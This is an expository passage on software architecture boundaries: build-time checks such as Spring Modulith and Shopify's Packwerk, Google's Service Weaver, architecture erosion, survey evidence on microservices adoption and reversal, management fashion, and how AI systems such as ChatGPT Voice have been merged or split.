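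Spring Modulith therefore adds a test that the team can run at every build. According to Spring's *Verifying Application Module Structure*, the test fails if one module uses another's internal classes, if modules depend on each other in a circle, or if a module uses something missing from its optional list of allowed dependencies. Circles are a problem because a change to any module in the circle can break all the others, so nobody can safely work on one alone.

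The toolkit also lets programmers start a single module for testing, with simple stand-ins for the others (JetBrains, 2026). A module that runs this way can't have many hidden dependencies on the rest of the program.

### Packwerk at Shopify

Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, had a much harder problem. By 2020 its main monolith contained more than 2.8 million lines of Ruby, a language that makes nearly every class available everywhere. In 2017 the company had sorted the files into folders for areas such as orders and checkout, but only an informal agreement kept the code in different folders separate. When engineers mapped the dependencies, they found that every component used more than half of the others.

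Shopify addressed this with Packwerk, a tool that examines code without running it. When the cart's code mentions a class called Price, Packwerk finds the file that defines Price and the package that file belongs to, then checks whether the cart has declared a dependency on that package. Shopify's previous tool recorded every call during testing and took over an hour. Packwerk took a few minutes, so the company could check each proposed change and reject those that broke a rule.

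The existing code broke the rules in many places, so Packwerk lists old violations and rejects only new ones. The company hoped programmers would gradually shorten the list.

Shopify needed a separate check for data. In Ruby on Rails, the framework Shopify uses, each database table usually has a class that represents it, and by convention any code may use that class. Shopify added a test that rejected new links between tables belonging to different components. The test missed other ways of sharing data, but the engineers kept it because it made people discuss whether each link was necessary.

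### Shopify's second thoughts

Shopify's *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024) describes the disappointments of the team that developed Packwerk. The lists of violations had grown with every new feature. When the team eventually cleared the list for one small package, Platform Essentials, it discovered a bug that left old entries in place after programmers had fixed every violation. Hardly anyone had noticed the bug in the years since Packwerk's release, so the team was probably the first to finish a list.

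Platform Essentials could not run by itself, even though it had no recorded violations or dependencies. Packwerk had missed start-up code, settings files and classes that Rails did not load automatically. According to Shopify's notes for users, it also ignores function calls and objects that one part of a program passes to another. For example, if the catalogue passes the cart a product object, the cart can change the stock by calling a function, without naming a catalogue class. Isolating Platform Essentials, a relatively simple package, took many months. Shopify now tests it separately on every change, which is a stronger check than Packwerk's because the code has to run.

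Shopify also removed Packwerk's privacy checks, which had required other packages to use only classes in a special public folder. A lot of poorly documented code had ended up in that folder, although nobody had meant it to be public. Programmers had also focused on designing interfaces when they should have asked whether one package ought to depend on another at all.

Some of the boundaries were in the wrong place. Programmers had put a class called "shop billing settings" in the billing package because of its name. But it also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, information the program needs for every request. Removing the resulting violations without moving the boundary sometimes made the code harder to understand.

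Shopify discussed dropping Packwerk but kept it, partly because it prevents new dependencies in the code that everything else relies on. Shopify's experience suggests that a build-time check can protect a boundary that already fits how the program runs, but does much less to create one.

### How Service Weaver placed components

Packwerk and Spring Modulith leave the program in one process. Google's Service Weaver, which Ghemawat and colleagues tested with the demonstration shop, let a team keep the same logical boundaries between modules while changing how the modules were divided among processes.

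A programmer would write the catalogue as a component with an ordinary interface in the Go language, listing a function that takes an item number and returns a price. The cart would call that function in the usual way. Service Weaver handled the rest:

1. A code generator found all the components and wrote the code for sending requests between them.
2. The compiler put everything into one program, which the team installed on every machine.
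3. On each machine, a small part of the program called a proclet asked the runtime, the software in charge of the whole application, which components to start there.
4. If the cart and the catalogue shared a process, the price request was a local function call. Otherwise, the generated code turned it into an RPC.
5. The runtime monitored the load and could add copies of a busy component, or move two components that often called each other into one process.

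The cart's code stayed the same wherever the catalogue ran. Interfaces were also easier to change. According to Google's *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023), developers working with fixed microservices had squeezed new features into the old interfaces. With Service Weaver, a programmer could change a function and all the code that called it in one edit, then release everything together.

### Atomic rollouts

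Versions can mix even when a team releases everything together. In a rolling update, a common release method, the team replaces the running copies of a program one by one, so the old version of the cart module may request a price from the new version of the catalogue and read pence as pounds.

In an atomic rollout, the team starts a complete new version beside the old one and gradually sends more customers' requests to it. Each request stays in the version where it starts, so the new cart calls only the new catalogue. But the shop needs enough machines to run both versions during the change, and a fault in payment can force the team to withdraw the catalogue's changes too.

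The two versions still share a database. If the new catalogue stores a price in pence and the old one reads it, the customer still sees the wrong price. Ghemawat and colleagues considered such interactions unavoidable and left open how to test for them. This gap is large because stored data caused most of the version mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found.

### Why Google stopped developing it

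Ghemawat and colleagues acknowledged that a company would need several programs if an application was too large for one team or its parts needed different release schedules. They hoped it would need fewer than with ordinary microservices. In *Service Weaver*, Johnson, Kharel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the system supported only Go and left developers to handle security and recovery from failures.

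The security gap is awkward because Google advertised the system as having the security of microservices. The runtime might put the cart and payment in one process to save time, so a team that wanted to protect payment would have to ensure they always ran in separate processes.

According to Service Weaver's GitHub page, the project would enter maintenance on December 5, 2024, with only critical fixes for six months, and Google planned to archive it on June 6, 2025. A banner on the page shows that it was not archived until March 4, 2026. Users had found Service Weaver hard to adopt because they had to rewrite large parts of their existing applications, according to the notice, so it "did not see much direct use".

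This shows how hard it is to move physical boundaries once a company has written its software around them, not that the system is slow or badly designed. Each existing service already contains code for finding other services, sending them data and handling their failures.

Spring Modulith requires less of its users and is still being developed. Spring lists 2.1.0 as the latest stable version. A team can mark an old module as "open", which lets other modules keep using its internal classes while the team tidies it. Packwerk's list of old violations serves the same purpose. These exemptions make the tools easier to adopt but let a team put off the tidying indefinitely.

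### How boundaries wear away

Merging services into one program can leave the logical design intact, as it did with Istio's control functions and Prime Video's detectors. But each later change to the code can bypass an interface between modules.

Architecture erosion is researchers' term for a growing difference between the structure designers intended and the one in the code (*Understanding Software Architecture Erosion*, 2021). A practitioner quoted in *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) described it as the point when "you can't know architecture structure and boundaries anymore". *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 studies and found causes such as hasty fixes, poor documentation and the loss of people who knew the design. Most of the tools in the review could detect erosion but did little to help prevent or repair it.

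In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined the instruction files developers write for AI coding agents and found 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which others. The code already broke at least 33 of these rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, usually because of older code, and nearly all of those violations remained. In many cases, the developers were describing a structure they wanted but the program had never had.

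Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in only 14 of 7,480 later changes to code that the rules covered, or about one in 530. At that rate, a company making 11,000 such changes a week, as many as Uber made in 2024, would add about 20 violations a week if nothing blocked them. The true rate is uncertain because the instruction files were mostly new and the automatic checker missed some violations. The researchers examined by hand 40 rules that the checker had reported as intact, and found that 5 had been violated.

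Violations also tend to remain in the code. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months, and architects often changed the design to match the code. In another study they cite, automatic checks let a team catch violations before each release.

It is unclear whether coding agents speed up erosion. Changes made with an agent's help broke the rules about 1.8 times as often as others, but there were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance. Ghimire and Damian mention one study in which agents' code lost its structure faster than people's during long tasks, and another that found no change in the number of structural problems after Java projects adopted agents. Language models can help check code, but *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*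 (2026) found them better at confirming that code follows a decision than at spotting code that doesn't.

### The network as a discipline

A programmer working on the cart may need to know how many kettles are in stock. In a monolith, one line of code may be enough to read the catalogue's internal records. If a build-time check blocks that line, the programmer can add an exception and promise to remove it later. If the catalogue is a separate service, the programmer has to ask its team for a new function, and the team can refuse. This is a good argument for microservices, and many of the Google developers whom Ghemawat and colleagues surveyed gave a version of it.

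Shopify's engineers disagreed, arguing that moving code to another machine doesn't improve its design, so a bad interface stays bad and now has network failures as well. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Microservices Is Dying*, also argue that physical separation has failed to stop dependencies from spreading. In their example, a document module starts requiring a folder name with each request for a list of files, so the search module that makes those requests has to change too, whether or not the two share a process. Wang and Zhang were promoting their own architecture, but Uber's distributed monoliths had the same problem.

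The two kinds of enforcement block different shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Build-time check | Separate services |
|---|---|---|
| The cart uses the catalogue's internal code | Blocked if the checker detects it | Blocked |
| The cart and the catalogue come to depend on each other | Blocked if the checker detects it | Possible |
| The cart reads the catalogue's database tables | Often possible | Possible unless the database refuses access |
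| A programmer wants an exception | Often a small edit | Needs a new function in the other service |

A network boundary also makes bad design decisions harder to reverse. Shopify could move its misplaced billing class within one program and release the change all at once. If billing had been a separate service, the engineers would probably have had to move data between databases and update every caller in stages.

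Using a network to enforce a boundary is therefore most useful where the boundary is unlikely to move and breaking it would do serious harm. Shopify stores credit card details in a separate service so that they don't pass through the rest of the system. It also separately runs the pages that shoppers see, but it did this to scale them independently, because they get far more traffic than the pages merchants use to manage their shops.

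## What surveys and reviews show about adoption and reversal

The companies described so far are too few and unusual to show how often teams merge services after dividing a program. A typical rate would help in judging whether divided AI systems are likely to merge. Researchers and survey firms have collected a fair amount of evidence on how many developers use microservices and why some companies gave them up, but much less on how many did.

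### Four cases in 32 sources

Su, Li and Taibi (2024), in *From Microservice to Monolith*, tried to find every published case of a return to a monolith. They searched four academic databases for titles and abstracts that mentioned microservices, monoliths and a word such as "return", "migrate" or "refactor". The search found 295 distinct papers, only one of which was relevant. The search terms also matched papers about splitting a monolith, which researchers have studied far more.

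A Google search produced another 198 results, 22 of them useful. Looking up the companies named in those articles led to nine more sources. The 32 sources described just four cases: Segment, Istio, Prime Video and InVision, a company that made design software.

At InVision, the least known of the four, a small team maintained the company's older software, which had spread over many repositories, programming languages, databases and monitoring dashboards. Each service also added to InVision's costs, because it needed a server, a database, logs and spare copies in case one failed. Like Segment, InVision had too many services for the number of people maintaining them.

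Su and colleagues sorted the companies' motives into five groups.

| Reason for merging | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cost | All four |
| Complexity | Istio, Segment, InVision |
| Scalability | Istio, Prime Video, Segment |
| Organization | Istio, InVision |
| Performance | Segment |

Cost applies to all four partly because the category is broad. For Prime Video, it means orchestration and storage charges. For Istio, it includes the effort of operating a complicated system, which could just as well count as complexity.

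Su and colleagues list performance as a reason for returning to a monolith, but their evidence from Segment is doubtful. They blame microservices for Segment's head-of-line blocking, although a passage they quote explains that the problem arose in the original single-queue system and was the reason for splitting it. Customers who shared a destination did later delay one another under microservices, so performance still played some part in the decision to merge the services.

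The review also lists six recommendations for a team that wants to merge its services. For example, the team should stop creating new services, decide whether to combine the databases, and use no more than two programming languages on the server. The citations for all six lead to the same two advice articles, so the recommendations are opinions rather than lessons from the four companies.

Su and colleagues write that returns to monoliths have become more frequent, but they counted articles rather than actual returns. The number was steady in 2021 and 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, the year of the Prime Video post. Ten of the 32 sources were about Prime Video, so one famous case may explain most of the rise. Nuthalapati nevertheless cites their review as documenting a "counter-trend".

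### Studies of companies that were splitting

Studies of migration to microservices are more common, but most cover a different stage. Nuthalapati summarizes one by Di Francesco, Lago and Malavolta, who surveyed practitioners in 2018. Participants struggled to agree on the boundaries between services and to involve the people who understood the business. The finished systems were often more complex than comparable monoliths.

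Badly placed boundaries could well lead a company to merge services a few years later, but a survey about the migration itself can't show how many companies do this. The four-year study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues is closer to what is needed, though it covered only one system and ended with the migration unfinished.

*Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 review from Tampere University in Finland, draws on 51 academic and industry sources from 2020 to 2025. According to the review, several organizations adopted microservices without the shared tools or team structure to support them, and the design did not work well. The sources were not chosen systematically, so the review does not show how common this problem is.

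### How many developers use microservices

The research firm SlashData asked 2,790 backend developers in June and July 2025 which technologies and approaches on a list they had used in the previous 12 months. It asked 2,792 backend developers nearly the same question in December 2025 and January 2026, and SlashData (2026) reports lower figures for most items in the second survey.

| Used in the previous 12 months | Mid-2025 | Around New Year 2026 |
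|---|---|---|
| Microservices | 46% | 39% |
| Observability tools, such as tracing | 28% | 21% |
| Streaming and messaging services | 26% | 20% |
| Kubernetes, which runs containers on many machines | 28% | 27% |
| Service meshes | 8% | 11% |
| Nothing on the list | 12% | 11% |

If both groups were simple random samples, chance alone would rarely change the microservices figure by more than about 2.6 percentage points. The fall of seven points in six months therefore probably has some other cause, but it doesn't necessarily mean that companies were merging services. Several other items fell by about as much, while the share of developers who had used nothing on the list hardly changed, so respondents in the second survey were reporting fewer items each.

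SlashData suggests that developers increasingly rely on internal platforms, which run their programs for them, and so may not realize which technologies they are using. This doesn't explain the fall in microservices very well, because developers are much more likely to know whether their program is one of many services than whether it runs on Kubernetes, which a platform can hide completely. Yet the use of Kubernetes fell by only one point.

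The mix of respondents may have changed too. In the later survey, 57% of Eastern European developers reported using microservices, compared with 39% overall, so a different balance of regions could change the overall figure. SlashData's published trend lines go back to 2020 but don't include microservices, and two measurements six months apart are too few to establish a trend.

Even a long series of such surveys might miss most mergers. A developer who has worked on any microservice in the past year can tick the box, whether the application has three services or 3,000. Segment's engineers could have ticked it both before and after they merged 140 services into one, because the company still used microservices elsewhere. The survey also counts developers rather than companies, so companies with many developers affect the result more.

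### Service meshes

In SlashData's surveys, the share of backend developers using a service mesh fell from 18% in the third quarter of 2023 to 8% two years later. Some writers treat the decline in mesh use as a sign that companies are merging services, since a company with fewer services has less need for a mesh.

However, SlashData's wider definition of a backend developer also affects this comparison, because the web developers it added tend to use less of this infrastructure. In the latest survey, 40% of the wider group used containers, but SlashData estimates that the figure would have been 58% for the older group. If the effect on service meshes were proportional, the new definition alone could lower their share from 18% to about 12%. The latest figure of 11% would correspond to about 16% of the older group. This calculation is rough, because web developers may differ more in their use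 of one tool than another, but it suggests that the new definition accounts for much of the apparent decline.

SlashData also offers other explanations. Meshes use extra processing power, other products have taken over some of their functions, and specialist teams now often run them, so most developers don't see them.

A separate annual survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that looks after open-source projects such as Kubernetes, found that mesh adoption fell from 50% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 (CNCF, 2025). These figures are several times higher than SlashData's because CNCF's respondents work for organizations that already use this kind of technology. Both surveys found a drop over roughly the same period, so some of the decline is probably real.

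But a company can drop its service mesh and keep its microservices. In the latest SlashData survey, mesh use rose while microservice use fell, so the two don't always move together.

### The claim that 42% are merging

Many articles repeat a much more dramatic figure. Wondrasek (2026), in *The Great Microservices Consolidation*, writes that CNCF's 2025 survey found that 42% of organizations that had adopted microservices were merging them into larger units. tianpan.co's *The Great Microservices Reckoning* gives the same percentage and source, but as the share that have already merged "at least some services".

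CNCF surveyed 628 people in September 2025, and its report on that survey contains no such finding. Wondrasek describes a different sample, the 689 people CNCF polled in the autumn of 2024. His figure of 80% running Kubernetes in production also matches the 2024 survey, and Nuthalapati cites that survey for it. Wondrasek's figures for the decline in service meshes come from SlashData, not from either CNCF survey.

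The claim that 42% of companies are retreating from microservices may have begun as a misreading. In CNCF's 2024 survey, whose sample the article describes, 42% of respondents were using a service mesh. A writer summarizing a fall to 42% in mesh use could easily have mistaken it for a retreat from microservices. This is a guess, and somebody may have calculated the figure from CNCF's raw data. But Wondrasek doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. The 3.8-point margin of error he quotes applies to the whole sample, and the margin would be larger for the respondents who had adopted microservices. The figure should not count as evidence until someone produces the question and the number of answers.

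The two wordings would also mean very different things if the number were correct. Suppose a company has 100 services, and each has a 1% chance of being merged into another in a given year. If these chances are independent, the company has about a 63% chance of merging at least one service that year. If it merged one and created ten new ones, it would count as having consolidated under tianpan.co's wording, even though it ended the year with more services.

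Kubernetes adoption figures don't show whether companies are splitting their programs or merging them. Nuthalapati treats the growth of Kubernetes as a sign that microservice-style systems are spreading. Wondrasek cites the same 80% figure in an article about companies merging services, and correctly explains that Kubernetes can run a monolith just as well.

### Why published cases can't give a rate

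Suppose 10,000 companies have adopted microservices and four have published accounts of going back to a monolith. The true rate of reversal depends on what share of the companies that went back wrote about it.

| Share of returning companies that publish | Companies that went back | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0.04% |
| One in 100 | 400 | 4% |
| One in 1,000 | 4,000 | 40% |

The number 10,000 is invented, but for any realistic number, four published cases are compatible with mergers being either extremely rare or very common.

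Most companies probably stay silent. Su and colleagues note that confidentiality rules prevent many from writing about their systems, and Newman cites embarrassment as another reason. Small mergers also attract little attention, since a team that combines two services in an afternoon will probably record it only in a release note. Companies that are satisfied with their services have no reversal to write about, so they don't appear in a review like this one.

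Published accounts probably make merging look more successful than it is. If half of all mergers helped, and teams were ten times as likely to write about those that did, then 10 out of every 11 published accounts would describe a success. The published savings are large. Besides Prime Video, Wondrasek mentions two smaller cases with savings of 87% and 82%. A merger that saved 10% might still have been worth doing, but the team would have had less reason to write about it.

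Su and colleagues observed that the articles they found reported benefits and no drawbacks. This is slightly too harsh, because Segment's engineers did describe weaker fault isolation and worse caching. But in none of the four cases did the engineers consider their own merger a failure, and such failures have very likely happened.

The same bias affects accounts of splitting. Netflix, Atlassian and Uber had large engineering departments and good results to report. A company that spent two years splitting its monolith, ran out of money and abandoned the project would be less eager to describe it. Published accounts therefore can't show whether splitting or merging works better on average.

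### What would give a true rate

Researchers would have to choose the companies before knowing what happened to them. They could take a random sample of applications that run as microservices today, and count the separately running services in each one every few months for five years. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, they would need

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384

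applications, plus extra to allow for companies that left the study or closed.

Surveys should record splits and mergers separately, because a company that merges ten services into others and creates ten new ones ends up with the same total. They should also note whether each merger combined repositories, releases or running processes. Measuring costs and failures in applications that stayed divided is just as important. If cloud bills fell by 20% for those applications too, a company whose bill fell by 20% after it merged its services would have saved nothing by merging.

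Cloud providers can already see how many programs each customer runs, and companies that sell tracing tools have records of which services handled each request. But a company that merged its services into one program might cancel its tracing subscription, and the seller's records would then miss the reversals that researchers want to count.

A cheaper method would be to add two questions to an existing survey, asking how many separately released services a developer's main application has now and how many it had two years ago. Some developers would misremember, and others would have joined the company too recently to know, but rough answers from 2,800 developers would still be more useful than another count of how many had used a microservice in the past year.

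## How much is fashion

Companies may have divided their programs to follow fashion or because doing so had become more practical. Architects copy famous companies such as Netflix, vendors promote designs that need their products, and engineers choose technologies that will help them get their next job. But faster networks, containers and machines rented by the hour also made it cheaper to run many small programs, while growing engineering departments made it harder to release one large program. If companies split their software mostly because others had, their choices are poor evidence of which divisions are useful.

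### Quality circles

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that some technique is at the forefront of progress. Consultants, management gurus, business magazines and business schools spread it. Managers have to look both efficient and up to date, and they often can't tell which technique works best, so they adopt whatever the people who judge them consider modern.

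Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. Nearly a third of American organizations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. The number of articles about them rose quickly until 1983 and had returned to its earlier level by 1986. According to a survey he cites, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted quality circles in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987.

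The desire for status may keep such waves of adoption coming. Well-regarded companies adopt a new technique partly to stand out, less admired companies copy them, and the well-regarded companies then need something newer.

A technique can rise and fall in popularity without being a fashion, because it may have solved a real problem that later went away. Abrahamson thinks social pressures compete with technical and economic ones, and one of his economic explanations closely resembles the history of microservices. A company that controls everything centrally leaves its departments too little freedom, so it decentralizes. Then it loses control and centralizes again. This cycle can happen without companies copying each other. In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), a reply to his critics, Abrahamson wrote that management fashions deserve serious attention because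 they are not only social and psychological.

### Fashions in information technology

Baskerville and Myers applied the theory to information technology in 2009 by studying publications. They found short bursts of interest in particular topics among both researchers and practitioners. *Information System Discipline, A Leader or A Follower?* describes this pattern as a sudden surge followed by a loss of interest.

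Other researchers disputed the interpretation. *Setting Our Research Agendas* (Myers, Baskerville and colleagues, 2010) summarizes a conference debate in which one side argued that these waves are better understood as the ordinary spread of innovations as people tell one another about them. Another participant, Neil Ramiller, accepted that fashion had a strong influence and complained that vendors, consultants and the press encourage executives to think difficult things are easy. He had heard a chief financial officer say that his company no longer needed to hire information systems professionals because it would get all its computing "from the cloud".

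A drop in publications doesn't prove that a technology was a fashion, because people also stop writing about a technology once it is ordinary. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) compared press coverage with what 109 large American companies planned to spend on eight technologies, such as e-commerce and data warehouses. Companies that articles mentioned more often alongside an increasingly popular technology tended to have better reputations the next year, even if they had not invested in it. For every $1 million a company did invest, its chief executive typically earned about $45,000 more the next year, regardless of how the company performed. These are correlations, but they suggest that executives can benefit from following a fashion even when it doesn't help their company.

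The companies that invested more than their peers had worse financial results in the first year but better ones by the third. Unlike quality circles, most of the technologies stayed in use after the excitement passed. So a technology can be both fashionable and useful, and a drop in publicity may not indicate how many companies still use it.

### Choosing technology for a résumé

Programmers use "résumé-driven development" as a joking name for choosing a technology because it will look good in a job application. Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues (2021), in *Résumé-Driven Development*, surveyed 591 people in mid-2020 to see how common this was. Of these, 130 answered questions about hiring and 558 about technical work, with 97 answering both. The researchers asked about "latest / trending" technologies in general, and their examples include microservices, Kubernetes and blockchain.

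| Statement | Group | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trends influence the technologies in our job advertisements | Hiring | 59% |
| Applicants prefer to work with trending technologies | Hiring | 71% |
| Using trending technologies makes me more attractive to employers | Technical | 82% |
| Using them makes me a better developer | Technical | 42% |
| I have knowingly chosen one that was not ideal for the job | Technical | 20% |

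Developers may be misjudging what employers want. When asked which applicants suited them better, 20% of the hiring group chose those with experience of trending technologies, 39% chose those with experience of established ones, and the rest had no general preference. But 59% said that trends affected their job advertisements, so such a mistake would be understandable. A follow-up article, *Resist the Hype! Practical Recommendations to Cope With Résumé-Driven Development* (2023), adds that hiring professionals look at a résumé for an average of seven seconds, which makes it tempting to fill one with fashionable names.

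It is less clear how often these beliefs affect real projects. The technical group ranked four influences on their choice of technology from 1 (least important) to 4. The system's requirements averaged 3.54 and the current staff's skills 3.06, far ahead of trends at 1.72 and the skills of future applicants at 1.69. The 20% who admitted to a bad choice may have made only one in their careers. If a typical developer had made ten technology choices, each with the same independent chance *p* of being bad, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.2, and *p* is about 2%.

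The true figure could easily be higher, since people may not admit to such a choice or even recognize it. About 90% of the respondents lived in Germany, and 102 were students. The survey also covered every kind of technology, so it can't show how many companies have microservices because an engineer wanted them on a résumé.

### Reasons for splitting

Taibi, Lenarduzzi and Pahl interviewed 21 practitioners with experience of migration for *Processes, Motivations, and Issues for Migrating to Microservices Architectures* (2017). Fifteen mentioned easier maintenance as a reason for moving, and fifteen mentioned scaling. Six said they had moved "because everybody does it", and their median rating for this reason was "fundamental", the highest on the scale. They mainly worried that the wrong technology might put them out of the market within a few years. Copying others can be a reasonable precaution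 for someone who lacks the resources to test both designs.

Imitation was a minor reason for migrating to microservices in *From Monolithic Systems to Microservices* (Auer, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, 2019). The 52 practitioners gave 97 reasons, led by maintenance (19), easier deployment (12) and team organization (11). Before migrating, they had considered about two measurements each on average, most often the number of bugs (16). But 4 of those 16 did not count bugs afterwards, so they could not use bug counts to check whether the migration had helped.

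The reasons companies give for changing architectures are weak evidence against fashion. If Abrahamson is right that managers need to look rational, even those who copied a famous company will cite maintenance and scaling. Companies' actions are more informative, especially when one company makes different choices for different products.

### Contagion or bad boundaries

In *Even Amazon can't make sense of serverless or microservices*, Heinemeier Hansson (2023) calls microservices a "zombie architecture", the latest strain of an "intellectual contagion" that keeps returning. He counts three waves: the remote components of Enterprise JavaBeans, the WS-\* web service standards, and microservices and serverless functions. He agrees that services made sense for Amazon, where no single team could understand the whole system. He thinks the harm began when companies copied the pattern to divide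 a single application that belonged to one team.

This fits Istio's old control plane, which a single team usually had to run. It is less convincing as a history, because most companies that gave up the earlier designs replaced them with other divided designs. That suggests they still had separate programs to connect.

Kelsey Hightower, a Google developer advocate known for promoting Kubernetes, had made a related criticism on Changelog's podcast *Go Time* in 2020. In an excerpt, *Monoliths are the future*, he describes a team whose monolith has become a mess because nobody enforced rules. The team splits it into 50 services, hoping to find "the engineering discipline we never had in the first place". It ends up with a distributed monolith, then has to add monitoring and tracing tools to keep it working. Hightower thinks people like such projects partly because they bring new spending and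 hiring. One reader commented that most advocates of microservices were companies selling tools for them.

Hightower still thought services made sense in some cases, such as when a bank with an old monolith builds its mobile banking as a new program that calls the old one. His criticism is hard to attribute to self-interest, because enthusiasm for microservices had helped make Kubernetes popular.

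Mooter, writing for Forrester after the Prime Video post, replied that critics were blaming services for badly chosen boundaries. With good boundaries, the code in each part belongs together (high cohesion) and each part depends little on the others (loose coupling). A team that splits a tangled program without improving cohesion or coupling will end up with many smaller tangled programs. He would make a split only when its benefit exceeded the complexity it added. That would usually mean keeping a monolith if one team could maintain it, and considering services if several teams were struggling to coordinate their releases.

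Mooter is right about distributed monoliths, but bad boundaries can't explain every failure. Prime Video, for example, fixed its monitoring tool without redrawing the boundaries between components. His argument is also hard to disprove if people can call any disappointing boundary a bad one. Still, he and Heinemeier Hansson both think that, in practice, one team with one application should rarely divide it.

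### Comparing the predictions

If companies mainly followed fashion, they would adopt microservices whatever their workload and drop them when companies they admired did, whereas their choices would vary with the workload if cost were the main cause.

| | Mostly fashion | Mostly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits | All kinds of companies, soon after admired ones | Companies with many teams, uneven loads or data to protect |
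| Choices at any one time | Similar for different workloads | Different for different workloads, even in one company |
| When companies merge | After admired companies do | When a division costs more than it saves |
| What remains | Very little | Boundaries that still save money or prevent harm |

The clearest evidence that practical trade-offs matter is that HongMeng's engineers use one body of source code but keep more services separate in cars than on phones. Chrome also isolates more sites on desktop computers than on Android, and Shopify keeps card details outside its monolith. Fashion can't easily explain such differences within one company.

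Cost also explains the timing of the mergers fairly well. Segment and Istio each merged their services to solve a specific problem, years before the Prime Video post made reversals a popular subject. Microservices also haven't collapsed as quality circles did. About 40% of backend developers still reported using them more than a decade after the approach got its name.

Steady use of microservices by 40% of developers wouldn't prove that 40% of applications needed them. In *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies*, Bendor, Huberman and Wu (2018) modelled people who combine their own judgment with their peers' choices when there is little objective evidence about a technique. In the model, the share of adopters soon settled at a level that couldn't be predicted from the starting conditions and was never zero or 100%.

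The original rise of microservices doesn't show which explanation is right either. Containers and cloud computing made services cheaper to run in the same years that Netflix and Amazon made them prestigious, so lower costs or fashion could explain the rapid growth.

Cost seems to explain better than fashion which service boundaries last, but fashion probably explains many of those that companies drew too early or too finely. A team can copy Netflix's architecture after one conference talk, but it then has to pay to run it every month. The evidence for cost comes mainly from large companies whose engineers measure such things. Smaller companies may follow fashion more closely, and hardly any of them publish their reasons. A better test would check, across several hundred companies, whether the number of services each one runs depends more on its teams and traffic or on recent announcements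 by its best-known competitors.

### Fashionable monoliths

Enthusiasm for monoliths can spread the same way. In a tweet quoted in The New Stack's *Kelsey Hightower and Ben Sigelman Debate Microservices vs. Monoliths*, Hightower predicted that monoliths would be "back in style" once people discovered the drawbacks of distributed monoliths. Many reports then treated Prime Video's change to one tool as Amazon's verdict on microservices. Writers still repeat the unsupported claim that 42% of companies are merging their services.

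Abrahamson's theory would also predict some of this. Once thousands of ordinary companies use microservices, they no longer make a company look advanced, and a well-known engineer may stand out more by praising the monolith. Heinemeier Hansson has done so since his 2016 essay "The Majestic Monolith", and he created a web framework that suits monoliths. That doesn't make him wrong, but he is as much a fashion setter as the consultants who sold microservices.

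Imitation and practical problems can also influence the same decision. Grafana Labs tells of an engineer, Veeramachaneni, whose growing collection of services had become slow to query and produced too much information. He was already tempted to return to a monolith, where all the logs would be in one place, when he read Segment's post about merging its services and thought, "yes, this makes so much sense". He came to favor what he called a "monomicrolith", a single program composed of microservices. Segment's example encouraged him, but he also had his own problem to solve. A team without such a problem would gain much less from copying Segment, and as Mooter warns, moving back to a monolith won't give a team the discipline it lacked before.

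## Where AI systems have merged and where they have split

AI companies have merged some systems and split others in response to pressure to make their products faster and cheaper. ChatGPT's voice feature, for example, began as a chain of three models, became a single speech model, and since July 2026 has used two models, one for speech and one for reasoning.

### Three kinds of division

Engineers call several arrangements "decomposition", and only some resemble comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many bounded services.

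The closest match to microservices is a system of specialized models, such as a speech recognizer that passes text to a translator. Developers can test the recognizer separately, and it can do little except recognize speech.

A multi-agent system usually runs several copies of one general model, each with its own instructions and context (the text it can see while it works). On a diagram this looks like CAIS, but any copy could do the others' jobs, and they all share the same weaknesses. A copy has a bounded role only if developers restrict its tools and information.

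Engineers also divide single models internally so that they run with less computation. In a mixture of experts, parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Engineers cannot take out one expert and test it on a subject such as medicine, because no expert can answer a question alone.

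Some companies also split the hardware that runs a model, using separate machines to read the prompt and to write the answer. Reading takes a lot of calculation, while writing mostly involves moving data in and out of memory. The companies can then scale each set of machines independently, as with microservices, without limiting what the model can do.

| | Can developers test a part alone? | Do the parts have different abilities? | Resemblance to CAIS |
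|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized models | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Copies of one general model | Yes | Only if their tools or information differ | Partial |
| Divisions inside a model or its hardware | Not as a working service | Not in any useful sense | None |

### From three voice models to one, then two

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the generations of ChatGPT Voice. In the original version, one model transcribed speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. In May 2024 OpenAI put the average delay at 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 as the language model. Transcription also lost the speaker's tone and pace, so a sarcastic "great" looked the same as a sincere one.

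Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with one model that took in audio and produced audio. It still needed a turn detector to detect when the user had stopped talking. ChatGPT interrupted the user if the detector triggered too early and kept the user waiting if it triggered too late.

GPT-Live listens while it speaks, so it needs no separate detector. But OpenAI moved harder work, such as web searches and difficult questions, to a separate model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. GPT-Live keeps talking until the result arrives. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that this work happens behind an asynchronous RPC boundary, which means the voice model sends a request without waiting for the reply. A slow search therefore can't interrupt the audio.

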